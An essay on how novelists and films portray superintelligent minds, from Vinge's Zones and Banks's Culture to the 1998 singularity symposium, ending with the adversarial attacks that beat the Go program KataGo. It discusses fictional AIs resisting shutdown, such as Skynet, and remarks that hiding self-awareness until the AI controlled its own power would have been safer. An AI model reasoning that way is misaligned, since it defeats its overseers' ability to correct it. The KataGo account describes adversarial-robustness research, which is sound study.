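Readers can learn a lot about an offstage mind from its effects. In *Echopraxia*, the Bicameral hive turns a tornado on Valerie's army, which frightens ordinary humans so much that somebody releases an engineered virus into the hive's monastery. Watts shows how powerful the hive is, and how seriously people take it, without showing any of its thoughts. Reactions like these are more convincing when they come from people able to judge the mind's abilities. When Beresford's prodigy converts a sum into shillings, a grocer on the committee triumphantly tells him he is wrong, and the headmaster, who knows more arithmetic, has to correct the grocer.

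Hilliard doesn't think effects and reactions are enough. Watts says repeatedly that the Bicamerals have gone beyond science by using faith and intuition, but Hilliard complains that readers never see this ability at work and mostly see other characters argue about whether to trust the hive. Hiding the posthumans' thoughts preserves their aura, but a reader who doesn't already believe in their superiority will find Brüks's fear and anger unreasonable. Hilliard grants that authors who show a superintelligence closely tend to make it seem mundane. He found the appendix, in which Watts explains what the Bicamerals did to their brains, more interesting than much of the novel.

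Readers who see only a plan's effects also can't tell why a mind preferred it to the alternatives, because the rejected ones have no effects. Valerie apparently wants to free vampires from their inability to tolerate one another, which keeps them from cooperating against humans. To do this, she starts a war with the Bicamerals, travels with them almost to the Sun, brings the infected Brüks back to the desert and injects him with something meant to alter the organism inside him. Before the voyage, nobody on the ship knew what the organism was. If Valerie could reprogram an unfamiliar form of life so quickly, she could presumably have developed a treatment for vampires without leaving Earth.

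There may be a good reason why that wouldn't have worked, one that Valerie knew and ordinary people couldn't understand. But a reader could defend any plan this way, even a foolish one, which is the cheat Watts warned against. The outcome doesn't vindicate her either, since the organism takes control of Brüks's body and kills her. A reader who had seen her reasoning could tell whether she had made a mistake or had just been unlucky.

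## Fictional worlds that limit, skip or hide superintelligence

In *Echopraxia*, Watts has to keep finding reasons why readers can't see what the Bicamerals are thinking. An author who builds a limit on intelligence into the laws or history of the setting only has to explain it once. Vinge told Strange Horizons in 2003 that readers of hard science fiction can often spot where an author has done this to keep "human-size characters" in the story.

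Vinge needed such limits in his own fiction. He liked both hard science fiction and stories on the vast scale of Olaf Stapledon's, but he forecast that interstellar empires would come after the human era. Three of his novels get around this problem in different ways.

### Sleeping through the singularity

*Marooned in Realtime* (1986) is a murder mystery set about fifty million years from now. Its characters got there in "bobbles", stasis fields inside which no time passes. They entered the bobbles at various dates, and when they came out everyone else had gone. About three hundred people remain. Nobody is sure whether war, an alien invasion or a singularity emptied the Earth, according to a reader's review of the novel (BigEnk, 2025).

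Nobody in the story was present when humanity disappeared, so Vinge can write about ordinary people with some very advanced machines. A human detective can solve the murder because a human committed it. The victim, Marta, plans to restart the human race with the survivors, but her killer strands her in normal time while the others jump ahead. She lives out her life on an empty planet, keeping a journal.

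Vinge also uses the departure dates to approach the singularity in steps. People who left later have better technology and remember a stranger world. The last to leave, Tunç Blumenthal, thinks humanity became something greater, but he missed the event too. So readers never learn what people turned into, or why no one declined and stayed behind.

The characters missed the singularity and have no eyewitness account of it. A good one might have told them a great deal, so their ignorance doesn't show that the singularity was beyond human understanding. The novelist Jo Walton, writing for Reactor, recalls admiring the idea of the singularity as fiction and being astonished by an afterword in which Vinge said he believed in it.

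### Zones that cap intelligence

In *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), Vinge made the limit on intelligence a law of nature. *A Book to Make You Fall in Love with Science Fiction All* (2017) presents this as his answer to a dilemma, since his best guesses about the future led to a world that was impossible to describe. Vinge told Lightspeed that the novel rests on the "magical assumption" that superhuman intelligence is impossible in certain parts of the galaxy. He divided the galaxy into four zones, listed here from the centre outwards.

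| Zone | Highest possible intelligence | Faster-than-light travel |
|---|---|---|
| Unthinking Depths | Below human | No |
| Slow Zone, which includes Earth | About human | No |
| Beyond | About human | Yes |
| Transcend | Superhuman | Yes |

The SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor* allows superhuman AI in the Beyond as well, but the table follows Vinge's own account.

Vinge said that without the zones, he could have had all these conditions in one universe only by moving forward in time as technology improved. The zones let him put starships and traders in the same century as godlike minds, and let his characters travel towards the singularity and come back. He called the zones a "very tunable restriction on progress".

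The plot depends on the restriction. Human researchers wake the Blight, an AI that has slept for five billion years, and it begins absorbing millions of civilisations. A ship escapes with a device that might stop the Blight and lands near the Slow Zone, where the Blight's powers are weaker. The device eventually extends the Slow Zone outwards over the Blight, so Vinge didn't have to invent a plan by which humans outwit a far superior mind.

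Vinge doesn't explain why thinking should depend on distance from the galactic centre. A brain and a computer obey the same physics, so a law that leaves human brains working but stops any machine from surpassing them would somehow have to respond to intelligence itself. In 1998 he suggested that the zones might be the work of a superhuman intelligence that people mistake for a force of nature. This would explain the rule, but only by adding another hidden superior mind.

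### Software that never becomes a mind

*A Deepness in the Sky* (1999) takes place in the Slow Zone, some 30,000 years before *A Fire Upon the Deep*. The characters have never heard of the zones. They know only that people have tried for thousands of years to build a machine with human-level general intelligence and have always failed. Readers of *A Fire Upon the Deep* know that the physics of the Slow Zone prevents it, but Vinge also worked out an explanation that doesn't depend on the zones.

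Vinge told *Lightspeed* that science fiction writers should take their favourite forecast and explain plausibly how it might fail. His own attempt, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007), begins with software projects that fail more and more spectacularly as developers try to use faster hardware. Nobody can make good use of new chips, so demand falls and manufacturers slow down, though they haven't reached any physical limit. Research that needed better computers then stagnates too. Vinge called the early years of this period the "Age of Failed Dreams". He still thought the singularity was the most likely future that avoided catastrophe.

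In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, Vinge described software's failure to keep up with hardware as a law in which the greatest possible effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the hardware's effectiveness. If hardware improves from a million units to a trillion, its base-ten logarithm goes from 6 to 12, so a millionfold improvement only doubles what software can do. Vinge had offered the same formula in 1998, when he said he wasn't claiming it was true.

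This history gives the novel much of its plot. Vinge's *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* (2005) describes programmers in such a world as choosing between software archaeology and reinventing the wheel, and in the novel people who can dig through ancient code have real power. Two human fleets, travelling slower than light, compete over a planet of spider-like aliens. The lack of AI gives the villains, who run one of the fleets, a motive to enslave people. They induce an obsessive concentration on a single task in their captives and use them for work, such as translation, that an AI might otherwise have done.

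But software failure alone wouldn't block every route to the singularity that Vinge listed in 1993. He doesn't really explain why thousands of years of biology never produced a better brain, unless the zones prevent that as well. Software failure is also a less permanent barrier, because a brilliant programmer might someday overcome it, while people in the Slow Zone can escape its limits only by leaving. The SF Encyclopedia points out that at the end the surviving spacefarers unknowingly set off in the wrong direction.

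### A ban on thinking machines

Frank Herbert's *Dune* (1965) limits machine intelligence by law instead of physics. About ten thousand years before the story, humans destroyed their thinking machines in the Butlerian Jihad, and their religion has since forbidden anyone to make a machine in the likeness of a human mind. The ban keeps human skill valuable, so Herbert could write about a far future in which noble families fight over a desert planet and trained people called Mentats do the work of computers.

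Religious horror may deter most people from breaking the ban, but Herbert needs it to deter nearly everyone, even though anyone who broke the ban would gain an enormous advantage. Suppose there are 1,000 inhabited worlds, each with the same independent chance in any century of secretly building a superintelligence. The ban has an even chance of surviving a hundred centuries only if each world's chance per century is below about 7 in a million.

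The ban also covers only machines, which leaves room for superior human minds. The Bene Gesserit, a sisterhood with a secret breeding programme, spend generations trying to produce a superior human and get one in Paul Atreides, who can see possible futures. Campbell, who serialised the novel in *Analog*, warned Herbert that this ability would make sequels hard to plot.

### Ranks of minds in Orion's Arm

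In Orion's Arm, a shared future history that volunteers have been writing online for more than two decades, people live alongside superior minds. The project's rules are based on Vinge's premise that lower minds can understand higher ones only dimly, if at all, but they replace his single singularity with a series, each separating one level of mind from the next. The highest minds rule most of civilised space as gods.

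Contributors write from the viewpoint of ordinary beings and deliberately leave the gods' affairs vague. Physical laws still apply to everyone, so no being can travel faster than light, however intelligent, and no machine is perfectly efficient. Within those limits, the project suggests stories about people who struggle in vain against fate, receive gifts from the gods or serve as their tools without realising it.

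The Orion's Arm policy on conflict between levels is stricter than most advice to novelists. Under the policy, a higher mind can think of any weakness that an author or reader can. It won't leave the keys within a prisoner's reach unless it wants the prisoner to escape. Lower beings may occasionally win through extraordinary luck, but they can almost never be sure that they have won, because another higher mind may have used them as tools for its own victory.

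The policy rules out a bad ending but can't supply a superhuman strategy. The project's numbers are similarly limited. In Orion's Arm's *Toposophic Mindmaps*, a mind one level above the ordinary can control more than 15,000 human-sized bodies at once. A contributor can build a scene on that figure, but it measures how much such a mind can do at the same time, not how much better it thinks.

The writers also have to explain why gods would keep people around. They say that each higher mind depends on a larger number of lower ones, as predators depend on their prey, in some way that ordinary beings can't understand. This lets the writers include the ordinary people their stories need without saying why the gods need them.

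### Refugees in *Accelerando*

Charles Stross's *Accelerando* (2005) follows three generations of a family through the singularity. Vinge told *Lightspeed* that the novel was "probably the most courageous walkthrough" he knew. Minds descended from uploaded people and automated companies eventually run an economy called Economics 2.0, which no human can join without becoming something else. These minds dismantle the inner planets to build computers, and the remaining humans retreat to floating cities in Saturn's atmosphere.

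Stross can therefore keep writing about family quarrels and politics while the solar system changes around his characters. Readers see what the successors do to Mercury, but they don't learn what a deal in Economics 2.0 is like or why anyone would want to make one. It is also unclear why minds that can take planets apart leave the refugees time to escape. According to Vinge, Stross said that by the story's 2070s he was no longer seriously claiming that the real thing would be like his description.

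Walton thinks science fiction would be better if writers worried less about the singularity. In her Reactor essay, she complains that they now feel they must either write about incomprehensible people or explain why no singularity has happened. She would like more stories with aliens, spaceships and comprehensible technology. Her complaint is a good reason for novelists to ignore the singularity, but it has no bearing on whether one will happen. She makes an exception for Vinge, and in *A finite future* (2011) she compares his constraint to the demands of verse, which pushed Keats and Frost into some of their best lines.

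### The 1998 symposium

A novelist can leave the world after the singularity blank because it is hard to write about, but saying that nobody can know anything about it is a claim about history. The economist Robin Hanson set out to have that claim examined. He explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998) that he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea. Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and an open email discussion followed.

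In *Comments on Vinge's Singularity*, which collects the thirteen responses, the physicist Michael Nielsen questioned whether superintelligent machines would take over every area in which people care about being dominant. He then assumed for the sake of argument that they would, and asked whether the future after that would be "unknowable", which he took to mean unpredictable. He argued that a future is predictable to some extent whenever people have reason to think some outcomes more likely than others. Nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole in the 1996 US presidential election, but the evidence made it very likely. By this standard, the world after the singularity would be completely unpredictable only if we had no reason to prefer any forecast of it to any other.

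The researcher Alexander Chislenko pointed out that unpredictability also depends on who is predicting. Most people already have no useful model of where technology is going, so for them the singularity has in a sense arrived. He preferred the term "Concept Horizon" because a horizon implies an observer and moves with them.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom objected that opacity is much stronger than ordinary ignorance, since it implies that nobody could ever acquire the missing knowledge. If that were true, he argued, people would have no reason to try to make the singularity go well, because they couldn't foresee what their efforts would do. Anyone who recommends a way of preparing for the singularity is therefore assuming that some of its consequences are foreseeable, though this argument doesn't prove that opacity is false.

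### What physics would still rule out

Nielsen suggested the laws of physics as one place to look for such knowledge. Under special relativity, a signal that travelled faster than light could be used to send messages into the past, and physicists have good reasons to think this is impossible. If they are right, a ruler 1,000 light years away can't answer a question in less than 2,000 years, however intelligent, so a galactic empire would have to leave many decisions to its provinces.

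People can also discover limits on technologies they can't yet build. In 1982 physicists used facts about quantum mechanics known since the 1920s to prove that no device can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state.

Nielsen's example from computing is Succinct Circuit Value, the problem of computing the output of an enormous logic circuit from a very short description of it. The work can grow exponentially with the length of the description. If it doubles with each extra symbol, 300 more symbols multiply it by about 2 × 10^90, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Nielsen wrote that no efficient method exists even for a quantum computer. Computer scientists have proved this only for ordinary deterministic computers, though most expect it to hold for quantum ones too.

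He admitted that such limits are arguably not the most interesting facts about the future. We can learn from them what superior minds can't do, but very little about their politics.

### What competition and goals might settle

Bostrom expected that if several independent superintelligences competed, economic reasoning would predict some of their behaviour. Suppose two groups start with equal resources, and one expands them by 2 per cent a year and the other by 1 per cent. After a thousand years, the first will have about 19,000 times as much as the second. An observer could predict that most resources would belong to minds that value growth, without understanding anything else about them. But the forecast fails if the groups agree to stop growing, or if one takes over at the start. Bostrom suspected that there might be only one superintelligence.

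Bostrom was also fairly confident that a superintelligence would colonise space in a sphere expanding at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. At half the speed of light, it would cross our galaxy in about 200,000 years. The galaxy is more than ten billion years old, so an earlier civilisation that expanded this way could have reached us by now, but astronomers see no sign of one. Vinge had suggested that such civilisations might be too strange for us to interact with. Bostrom rejected this explanation, so he has to assume that none arose close enough to have reached us. Stross offers a third explanation in *Accelerando* that is plausible enough to put Bostrom's forecast in doubt. His advanced minds stay near their own star because they would lose their fast connections to one another if they left.

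Goals may tell us more about the future than competition does. Bostrom developed his argument about the creators' values into a "track hypothesis". It holds that the future will settle into one of a fairly small number of final states, each containing as much as possible of whatever the dominant minds value. Minds that cared only about park benches, for example, would fill space with them. If the hypothesis is right, people could work out where each plausible set of values would lead.

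Bostrom admitted that even people who knew a superintelligence wanted to maximise pleasure might be unable to work out what arrangement of matter would do so, or to imagine what living in it would be like. He thought posthumans could be as incomprehensible to us in this sense as we are to goldfish, even if we could still predict much of their behaviour.

### How much the old world would slow things down

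Other commenters doubted that the change would be sudden enough to make existing knowledge useless. Hanson considered an engineer who keeps making itself 1 per cent smarter. If the first improvement takes a year and each later one takes proportionally less time, the engineer will make infinitely many improvements in 101 years. But if each improvement is also 2 per cent harder than the last, progress slows, because each step takes about 1 per cent longer than the one before. Hanson thought the second pattern more typical, because people usually make the easiest improvements first.

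The philosopher Max More expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", because a superintelligence would still need money, other people's cooperation and the results of experiments. If a medical trial has to follow patients for five years, thinking faster won't shorten it. More noted that businesses had used computers for decades before they saw clear gains in productivity. His argument is strongest for the first years, while superior minds still depend on human organisations. Vinge expected these minds to build their own infrastructure soon, and More himself allowed that advanced robotics and nanotechnology could remove much of the delay.

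Yudkowsky, then a young advocate of the singularity, took the opposite view. He argued that people who describe life after the singularity rely on assumptions from evolution, everyday physics and game theory that would no longer hold. He asked whether there would still be conflicting goals, limited resources or even more than one agent. This is a serious objection to forecasts based on competition, which assume all three. But after rejecting other people's grounds for prediction, Yudkowsky still made forecasts of his own. He stated as facts that the singularity happens to every intelligent species and that its final stage is rapid, and he was confident that it would be good.

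Vinge conceded more than Yudkowsky did. He admitted that he had no decisive argument against Hanson, who saw only the usual "fog of possibilities" where Vinge had seen a wall. Vinge's intuition still favoured the strong claim, but he had found a more moderate view increasingly plausible over the previous five or ten years. He imagined a creature that unconsciously coordinates vast amounts of information, while the part that makes decisions is not much deeper than a human being. To humans, it would seem like a person with extraordinarily good intuition. A novelist could write such a creature's conscious thoughts, but would still have to come up with the intuitions.

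Hanson accepted early in the email discussion that Vinge didn't literally mean "unknowable". Nine days later he gave up trying to focus the debate on Vinge's concept, which seemed to him to mean only that big changes will come once superhuman minds exist.

Another commenter, Mitchell Porter, suggested that people list the questions on which their scenarios disagree and draw a grid with one axis for each question. Each combination of answers would have its own cell, and the empty cells would show which futures nobody has worked out. With ten yes-or-no questions, the grid would have 1,024 cells. Vinge liked the idea and said that for a science fiction writer, almost every cell would have stories in it.

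## Superintelligent butlers, humanlike mistakes and other inconsistencies

An author who neither limits a superior mind nor hides it has to show it acting. The character is inconsistent if readers see it act with less ability than the author claims it has. For example, if a novelist says that a warship's AI can outwit any admiral but has it fly into an ambush that a cadet would have noticed, either the claim or the scene is wrong.

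Fiction can portray a superintelligence inconsistently in at least six ways. The superintelligence may spend its time on household service, miss an obvious option, or lose to a much weaker opponent. It may also chat at human speed even in an emergency, leave the world unchanged, or have human motives that the story doesn't explain.

### A test for inconsistency

Sci-fi Interfaces' *Evaluating strong AI interfaces in sci-fi* begins with believability, asking whether an AI could exist and behave as a film depicts it. It lets writers off explaining how anyone built the AI, because nobody can expect a screenwriter to have solved that problem. It then asks what the AI wants, what it can do and what limits it. Those questions suggest a test that a reader can apply to a single scene:

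1. State the ability the author claims for the mind, and the mind's goal in the scene.
2. List what it could do there, given what it knows and what it controls.
3. Ask whether an ordinary reader can find a better option within a few minutes.

If the reader can think of a better option, and nothing in the story explains why the mind didn't take it, the scene contradicts the claim of superintelligence. Like the audience test that Ultron's plan failed, this test can show that a mind isn't a genius but not that it is one. The reader's idea may also be worse than it looks. An odd choice deserves the benefit of the doubt if it comes from a proven player like Deep Blue, but not from RandomBlue, and readers have only the author's word for how strong a fictional mind is.

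The test depends heavily on what the author has claimed. In 2026 the blog TechnoLlama complained that most fictional computers, including those on the ships in *Star Trek* and *Project Hail Mary*, are less useful than the leading AI models of that year. That may be true, but nobody in *Star Trek* describes the ship's computer as a superior mind, so it is out of date rather than inconsistent. TechnoLlama also explains that writers keep such machines dull because a brilliant computer would solve the plot, and a smarter one aboard the *Hail Mary* would make the ingenuity of the human hero and his alien friend less impressive. An author risks inconsistency by claiming that a machine is brilliant while still wanting the humans to solve the problems.

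### Missed options and easy defeats

TechnoLlama finds that the motives of evil AIs tend to be disappointing or senseless, and gives *The Matrix* (1999) as an example. In the film, humans at war with intelligent machines darken the sky to cut off their solar energy. The machines win anyway, then confine most of humanity in a simulated world and use people's bodies to help power their civilisation.

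The machines in The Matrix can defeat every army on Earth and simulate a city down to the taste of a steak, yet they use humans as a source of energy. A resting adult gives off about 100 watts of heat, all of it from food, so the machines have to put in at least as much energy as they get out. They would do better to burn the food. A character also mentions that the machines have a form of nuclear fusion, in which case they don't need the people. A viewer who remembers school physics can quickly find both objections. The machines might have kept humans alive for some other reason, such as curiosity or pity, but the film doesn't give one.

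A missed option can be much smaller. In *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, the android Data calculates faster than any of his crewmates, but he usually works the ship's consoles with his fingers, as they do. A viewer used to wireless devices may wonder why he doesn't connect directly.

Scenes in which a computer is suddenly defeated are harder to defend. In *Logan's Run* (1976), the computer that runs an underground city hears an answer it doesn't expect and explodes, which brings down the whole city. Sci-fi Interfaces calls this stupid. The computer could have repeated the question, ignored the answer or reported an error. The site also mocks the original *Star Trek* for machines that explode when they hear a paradox. In the episode "I, Mudd", a man tells an android that he is lying, and the android breaks down trying to work out whether this is true, though the sentence wouldn't trouble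 a human. A program could get stuck on such a sentence, but programmers routinely prevent this by limiting how long a program spends on one step.

### A planet-sized brain in service

Marvin, the robot in Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, has a "brain the size of a planet", but his shipmates have him fetch visitors to the bridge, and he complains about it constantly. TechnoLlama describes Marvin fondly. Adams wastes the robot's intelligence on purpose, as a joke.

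Other writers make a superior mind a servant without acknowledging that this is odd. In *Her*, Theodore buys Samantha as a product, and one of her first jobs is to sort his email. Sci-fi Interfaces objects that she is fully sentient and was sold into servitude, which the film ignores.

Suppose a household has a butler that thinks 10,000 times as fast as a human. A ten-minute chat with its employer lasts 100,000 minutes for the butler, or about 69 days. If the employer speaks 1,500 words in that time, the butler hears about 22 words a day. Carrying a tray upstairs takes one minute for the employer and about a week for the butler. A reader can easily think of better ways for the butler to spend its time.

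An author can reply that the job takes only part of the butler's attention. If answering its employer takes no more thought than it would take a human, the conversation needs only a ten-thousandth of the butler's capacity. It could do all the thinking of a human butler's eight-hour day in less than three seconds. This works only if the butler can divide its attention, since otherwise it has to wait through every pause in the conversation.

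The Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks based a fictional civilisation on this reply. His novels about the Culture, which began with *Consider Phlebas* in 1987, describe some thirty trillion people who live among enormously powerful AIs called Minds. In The New Atlantis' *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks*, the critic Alan Jacobs describes how a Mind runs every function of a starship or an Orbital, a ring-shaped habitat millions of kilometres round, while looking after the inhabitants' contentment and taking their orders through terminals. A hostile reader could call a Mind a butler with far more ability than the job requires.

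*A Few Notes on the Culture* (Banks, 1994) gives most chores to machines well below consciousness, and the Culture designs each job so that such a machine can do it. A Mind would see the computer running a factory as a glorified calculator, no more exploited than an insect that pollinates a fruit tree. Some jobs need an intelligent supervisor, but Banks argued that the work would be light and challenging enough to enjoy. In a 2010 interview published by Strange Horizons, he compared such work to playing a well-designed game.

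Banks doesn't quantify the effort in the essay. According to Wikipedia's *The Culture*, the Minds leave high-level work to their subroutines. Another copy of the article describes an Orbital's Mind as running all the Orbital's vital systems while talking with millions of people. The imaginary butler could hold only 10,000 conversations at once, so a Mind that talks with a million people needs at least a hundred times the butler's capacity.

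Banks also denied that the Minds are really servants, even though they look after humans. He wrote that humans aren't needed to run a starship and that their status aboard is somewhere between "passengers, pets and parasites". If they suggest a detour to watch a supernova, even the most arrogant ship at least pretends to listen.

If serving people takes a superintelligent mind little effort, readers may wonder what it does with the rest of its capacity. Banks's answer was that the Minds know the laws of physics very well but still have a strong desire to experience and understand the galaxy, most of which is unexplored. An author who says that a household AI uses only a ten-thousandth of its capacity on the dishes should likewise have some idea of what it does with the rest.

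An author can instead say that the butler serves because it wants to. Its designers might have made it enjoy the work, in which case the 69 days needn't bore it. Banks's list of what designers build into the Culture's AIs includes the desire to live, to experience things and to understand them, but not the desire to serve. He thought it quite possible that such AIs would help the civilisation that made them, though he admitted that real ones might refuse to have anything to do with people. Even in the Culture, a few AIs turn out badly and can choose between redesign, a more limited role and exile.

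A desire to serve explains why the butler took the job, but not why it limits itself to a butler's ordinary duties. If it is devoted to a family and intelligent enough to cure cancer, readers will expect it to do more than make the grandmother comfortable when she falls ill. The author has to either make the butler care only about carrying out orders, not about the people who give them, or forbid it to practise medicine. Banks avoids the problem by showing how people benefit from living with Minds. His humans are born free of inherited disease, live for three and a half to four centuries, and never have to work for a living.

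### One new machine in an old world

Few stories follow a superior mind's effects as far as Banks did. On the podcast *The Jim Rutt Show*, Robin Hanson complained about how the television series *Black Mirror* treats brain emulations, which are computer copies of particular people's minds. He estimated that they appear in about a third of the episodes. He thinks they would disrupt society as much as the Industrial Revolution or even the invention of farming did, but the series usually adds one emulation to an otherwise familiar world. In the episode he described, a company sells copies of a singer's mind to her fans so that they can chat with her.

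An emulation is no cleverer than the person it copies, but the same test applies to its owners. A company that can sell a singer's mind as a toy could also make a million copies of a good engineer and put them to work, for itself or for hire. Most viewers could think of that while watching. An author could explain why nobody has done it by setting the story in the week of the invention or by making each copy ruinously expensive, but neither explanation works when the copies are sold as mass-market toys.

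The computer scientist Donald Knuth noticed a similar gap in fiction about the singularity. Novelists had written for decades about life after it, he remarked in a passage quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog (2023), but as far as he knew, none had realised that there would almost surely first be a period when machines were perhaps 0.01% intelligent and millions of people could use them at almost no cost. A story that jumps from ordinary computers to a godlike one leaves out the years when people would have learned to live with the machines in between and written laws about them.

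Knuth's "not a single novelist" is too strong. One portrayal TechnoLlama admires is Vinge's own novel *Rainbows End* (2006), in which modest AI assistants are everywhere, helping people research, translate and organise information.

### Talking at human speed

A fast mind has to speak slowly for a human to follow it, but it shouldn't seem to stop thinking while it talks. If a hero needs one second to reach the off switch, a mind running at 10,000 times human speed has almost three hours to consider its response. The machine in Fredric Brown's "Answer" acts in time, since its lightning strikes before the man reaches the switch. A villainous AI can sensibly lecture the hero for ten minutes if it uses a little of its attention for the lecture and the rest to lock the doors, but it is inconsistent for the hero to cross the room during the lecture and catch it by surprise.

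Thinking faster won't make a robot guard move down the corridor any faster, though, just as it wouldn't shorten More's medical trial. The mind can therefore lose such a race even after days of subjective preparation. An author who wants it to lose should give it plenty of time to think but few ways to act.

The Minds' speed is more convincing than their manner. In the Culture novels, battles can be over in microseconds, which leaves human crews nothing to do. But TechnoLlama finds the Minds the most disappointing of humanlike AIs, because their conversation and the glimpses readers get of their thinking are so human. In *Excession* (1996), Minds send one another long messages full of jokes and irritation that no human in the story is meant to read, so a wish to put humans at ease doesn't explain their manner. Banks could have claimed to be translating the messages, but readers would then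 be seeing his paraphrase and not the Minds' conversation.

### Motives that need a cause

Fetlińska (2018), in *The Machine Minds in Iain M. Banks's Culture Series*, examined *Excession* and two later novels and found several similarities between the Minds and their humans, including highly developed emotions, though she accepts that organic and machine minds in the books also differ greatly. Humanlike emotions aren't inconsistent in themselves, since a designer could include them, and the Culture's designers did include curiosity and enjoyment.

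Banks went further in the interview, arguing that the Culture's values, such as empathy and altruism, belong to sentient beings in general and not only to humans. He made a similar assumption in his essay when he wrote that an AI would find the idea of filling the universe with copies of itself mad and, worse, boring.

That is true of an AI whose designers made it curious. An AI whose only goal was to make copies would have no reason to be bored by its ten-billionth copy, because boredom is useful to animals that need to try new things and doesn't come automatically with intelligence. Banks had explained his own characters' motives well, but he then attributed the same motives to AIs that his explanation doesn't cover.

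TechnoLlama objects to self-preservation as a motive, and gives Skynet from the *Terminator* films as an example. In *Terminator 2* (1991), Skynet is a US military system that becomes self-aware. Its operators panic and try to shut it down, so it launches nuclear missiles at Russia to provoke retaliation. Skynet has the same reasonable motive as the machine in "Answer", which is to avoid being switched off. But its plan is obviously risky, because a nuclear war would wreck many of the power stations and factories that keep it running. Hiding its self-awareness until it controlled its own electricity supply might have been safer, although the operators' panic may have left it few alternatives.

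HAL, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), has a cause for its behaviour too, since conflicting orders drive it mad. TechnoLlama finds such stories unsatisfying because they put all the blame on the makers. This complaint is about the moral of the story, and HAL remains a consistent character.

TechnoLlama prefers the Blight in Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep* and describes the character as more alien than evil. When a character's motives are alien, readers can't show that it chose badly, because they don't know what it ultimately wants. But the Blight also needs to survive, and readers can judge how well it goes about that.

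### Mistakes that any mind could make

A superior mind can fail without making a mistake that a reader could have avoided, for example because it lacks information. If a child rolls a die to choose each move in rock-paper-scissors, a mind that can't predict the roll will win no more often than another child would.

Chaos also limits what a superintelligence can predict, because tiny errors in what it knows grow until they spoil the forecast. If errors in a weather forecast double every two days, measuring today's weather a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about twenty days. The AIs in Banks's Culture have this limit too. They understand the laws of physics quite comprehensively but are far from having mapped the results of fifteen billion years of chaotic interactions.

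Any mind can also lose to an equal opponent. When two superintelligences fight over something that only one can have, at least one of them fails, even if neither makes a mistake.

In *Look to Windward* (2000), the Culture secretly interferes in the politics of another species, the Chelgrians, and causes a civil war. The Strange Horizons interviewer suggested that this proved the Culture's statistical approach to such interventions was flawed. Banks replied that even with good statistics and good intentions "you'll never get it right every time", and that the Culture adds each failure to its statistics and becomes more cautious.

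The arithmetic supports him. If each intervention has a 99 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of a hundred independent interventions fails is about 63 per cent. One disaster is therefore weak evidence against the Minds' judgement. Because a good decision can turn out badly, a reader should judge a decision by what the mind knew at the time.

### How to beat a superhuman Go program

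None of these limits would excuse a superior mind that has all the relevant facts and still makes a mistake a beginner would avoid. KataGo, a real program that plays Go far better than any human, has made such a mistake. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture stones by surrounding them. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained another program solely to beat KataGo.

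The attacking program trained by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo, whereas AlphaZero and KataGo had trained by playing against themselves. It learned only from its own moves, and it used KataGo's neural network to predict KataGo's replies. The first attack tricked KataGo into passing, which ended the game, when KataGo was behind on points under the rules in use. It won 99.9 per cent of games against a version of KataGo that chose moves without looking ahead. The researchers then blocked the trick by forbidding KataGo to pass while passing could still affect the result, and the attack lost all 1,000 test games.

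A second attack, trained against the repaired program, gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a smaller group, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99 per cent for most of the game, and often corrects the estimate only one move before it loses the ring. Amateur players easily beat the attacking program, because it is only good at exploiting KataGo.

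One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the ring attack from game records. Playing on a public server without a computer's help, he won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program. He even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose.

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began including ring positions in a small share of its training games. The original attack soon stopped working, but Wang and colleagues retrained it and started winning again. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences. The first was the developers' own, with more training. For the second, they alternated between improving the defender and improving the attacker for nine rounds. For the third, they built a new Go program with a different kind of neural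 network, a vision transformer, in case KataGo's network design caused the weakness.

The table shows how well the ring attack did after it was retrained against each defended program. "Visits" measures how much the program searches before each move, and KataGo is already superhuman at 4,096 visits.

| Program under attack | Visits per move | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original KataGo | 4,096 | 97% |
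| Original KataGo | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo trained on ring positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| The same, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The figures in the first three rows come from Wang and colleagues, and the rest from Tseng and colleagues. More searching helped KataGo, but at ten million visits it needed over an hour per move on a good home computer and still lost most games. The defences made attacks harder but didn't stop them. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated trick that beat the December 2023 version in 91 per cent of games at 512 visits. KataGo needlessly gives away two stones as if it could take one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture.

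Tseng and colleagues point out that people can easily teach a novice to defend against the ring attack. KataGo saw many examples in training and learned to stop particular versions of the attack, but a ring of a slightly different shape could still fool it. It plays better than any human in nearly all the positions that come up in normal games, but worse than a beginner in a few unusual positions.

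### When a blunder is realistic

These experiments make it more believable that a mind could be brilliant in general and foolish in one narrow situation. They also suggest that an author should place the weakness outside the mind's experience, as the rings were for KataGo, which had mostly played against itself, and give its enemies a chance to find it. Wang and colleagues could run KataGo as often as they liked, and training the ring attack took the equivalent of about six years on a single powerful processor. A hero who steals a copy of the villainous AI and experiments on it for months has a comparable opportunity, unlike one who defeats it with a riddle at their first meeting.

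KataGo also doesn't learn during a match, and it can lose to the same trick a hundred times in a row until somebody retrains it. A superintelligence should be able to work out why it lost. Its first blunder can be realistic, because a superintelligence need only surpass people in nearly every field, which leaves room for a blind spot. A second blunder of the same kind needs a further explanation, such as an attack too quick for the mind to study or a restriction that stops it from changing itself.

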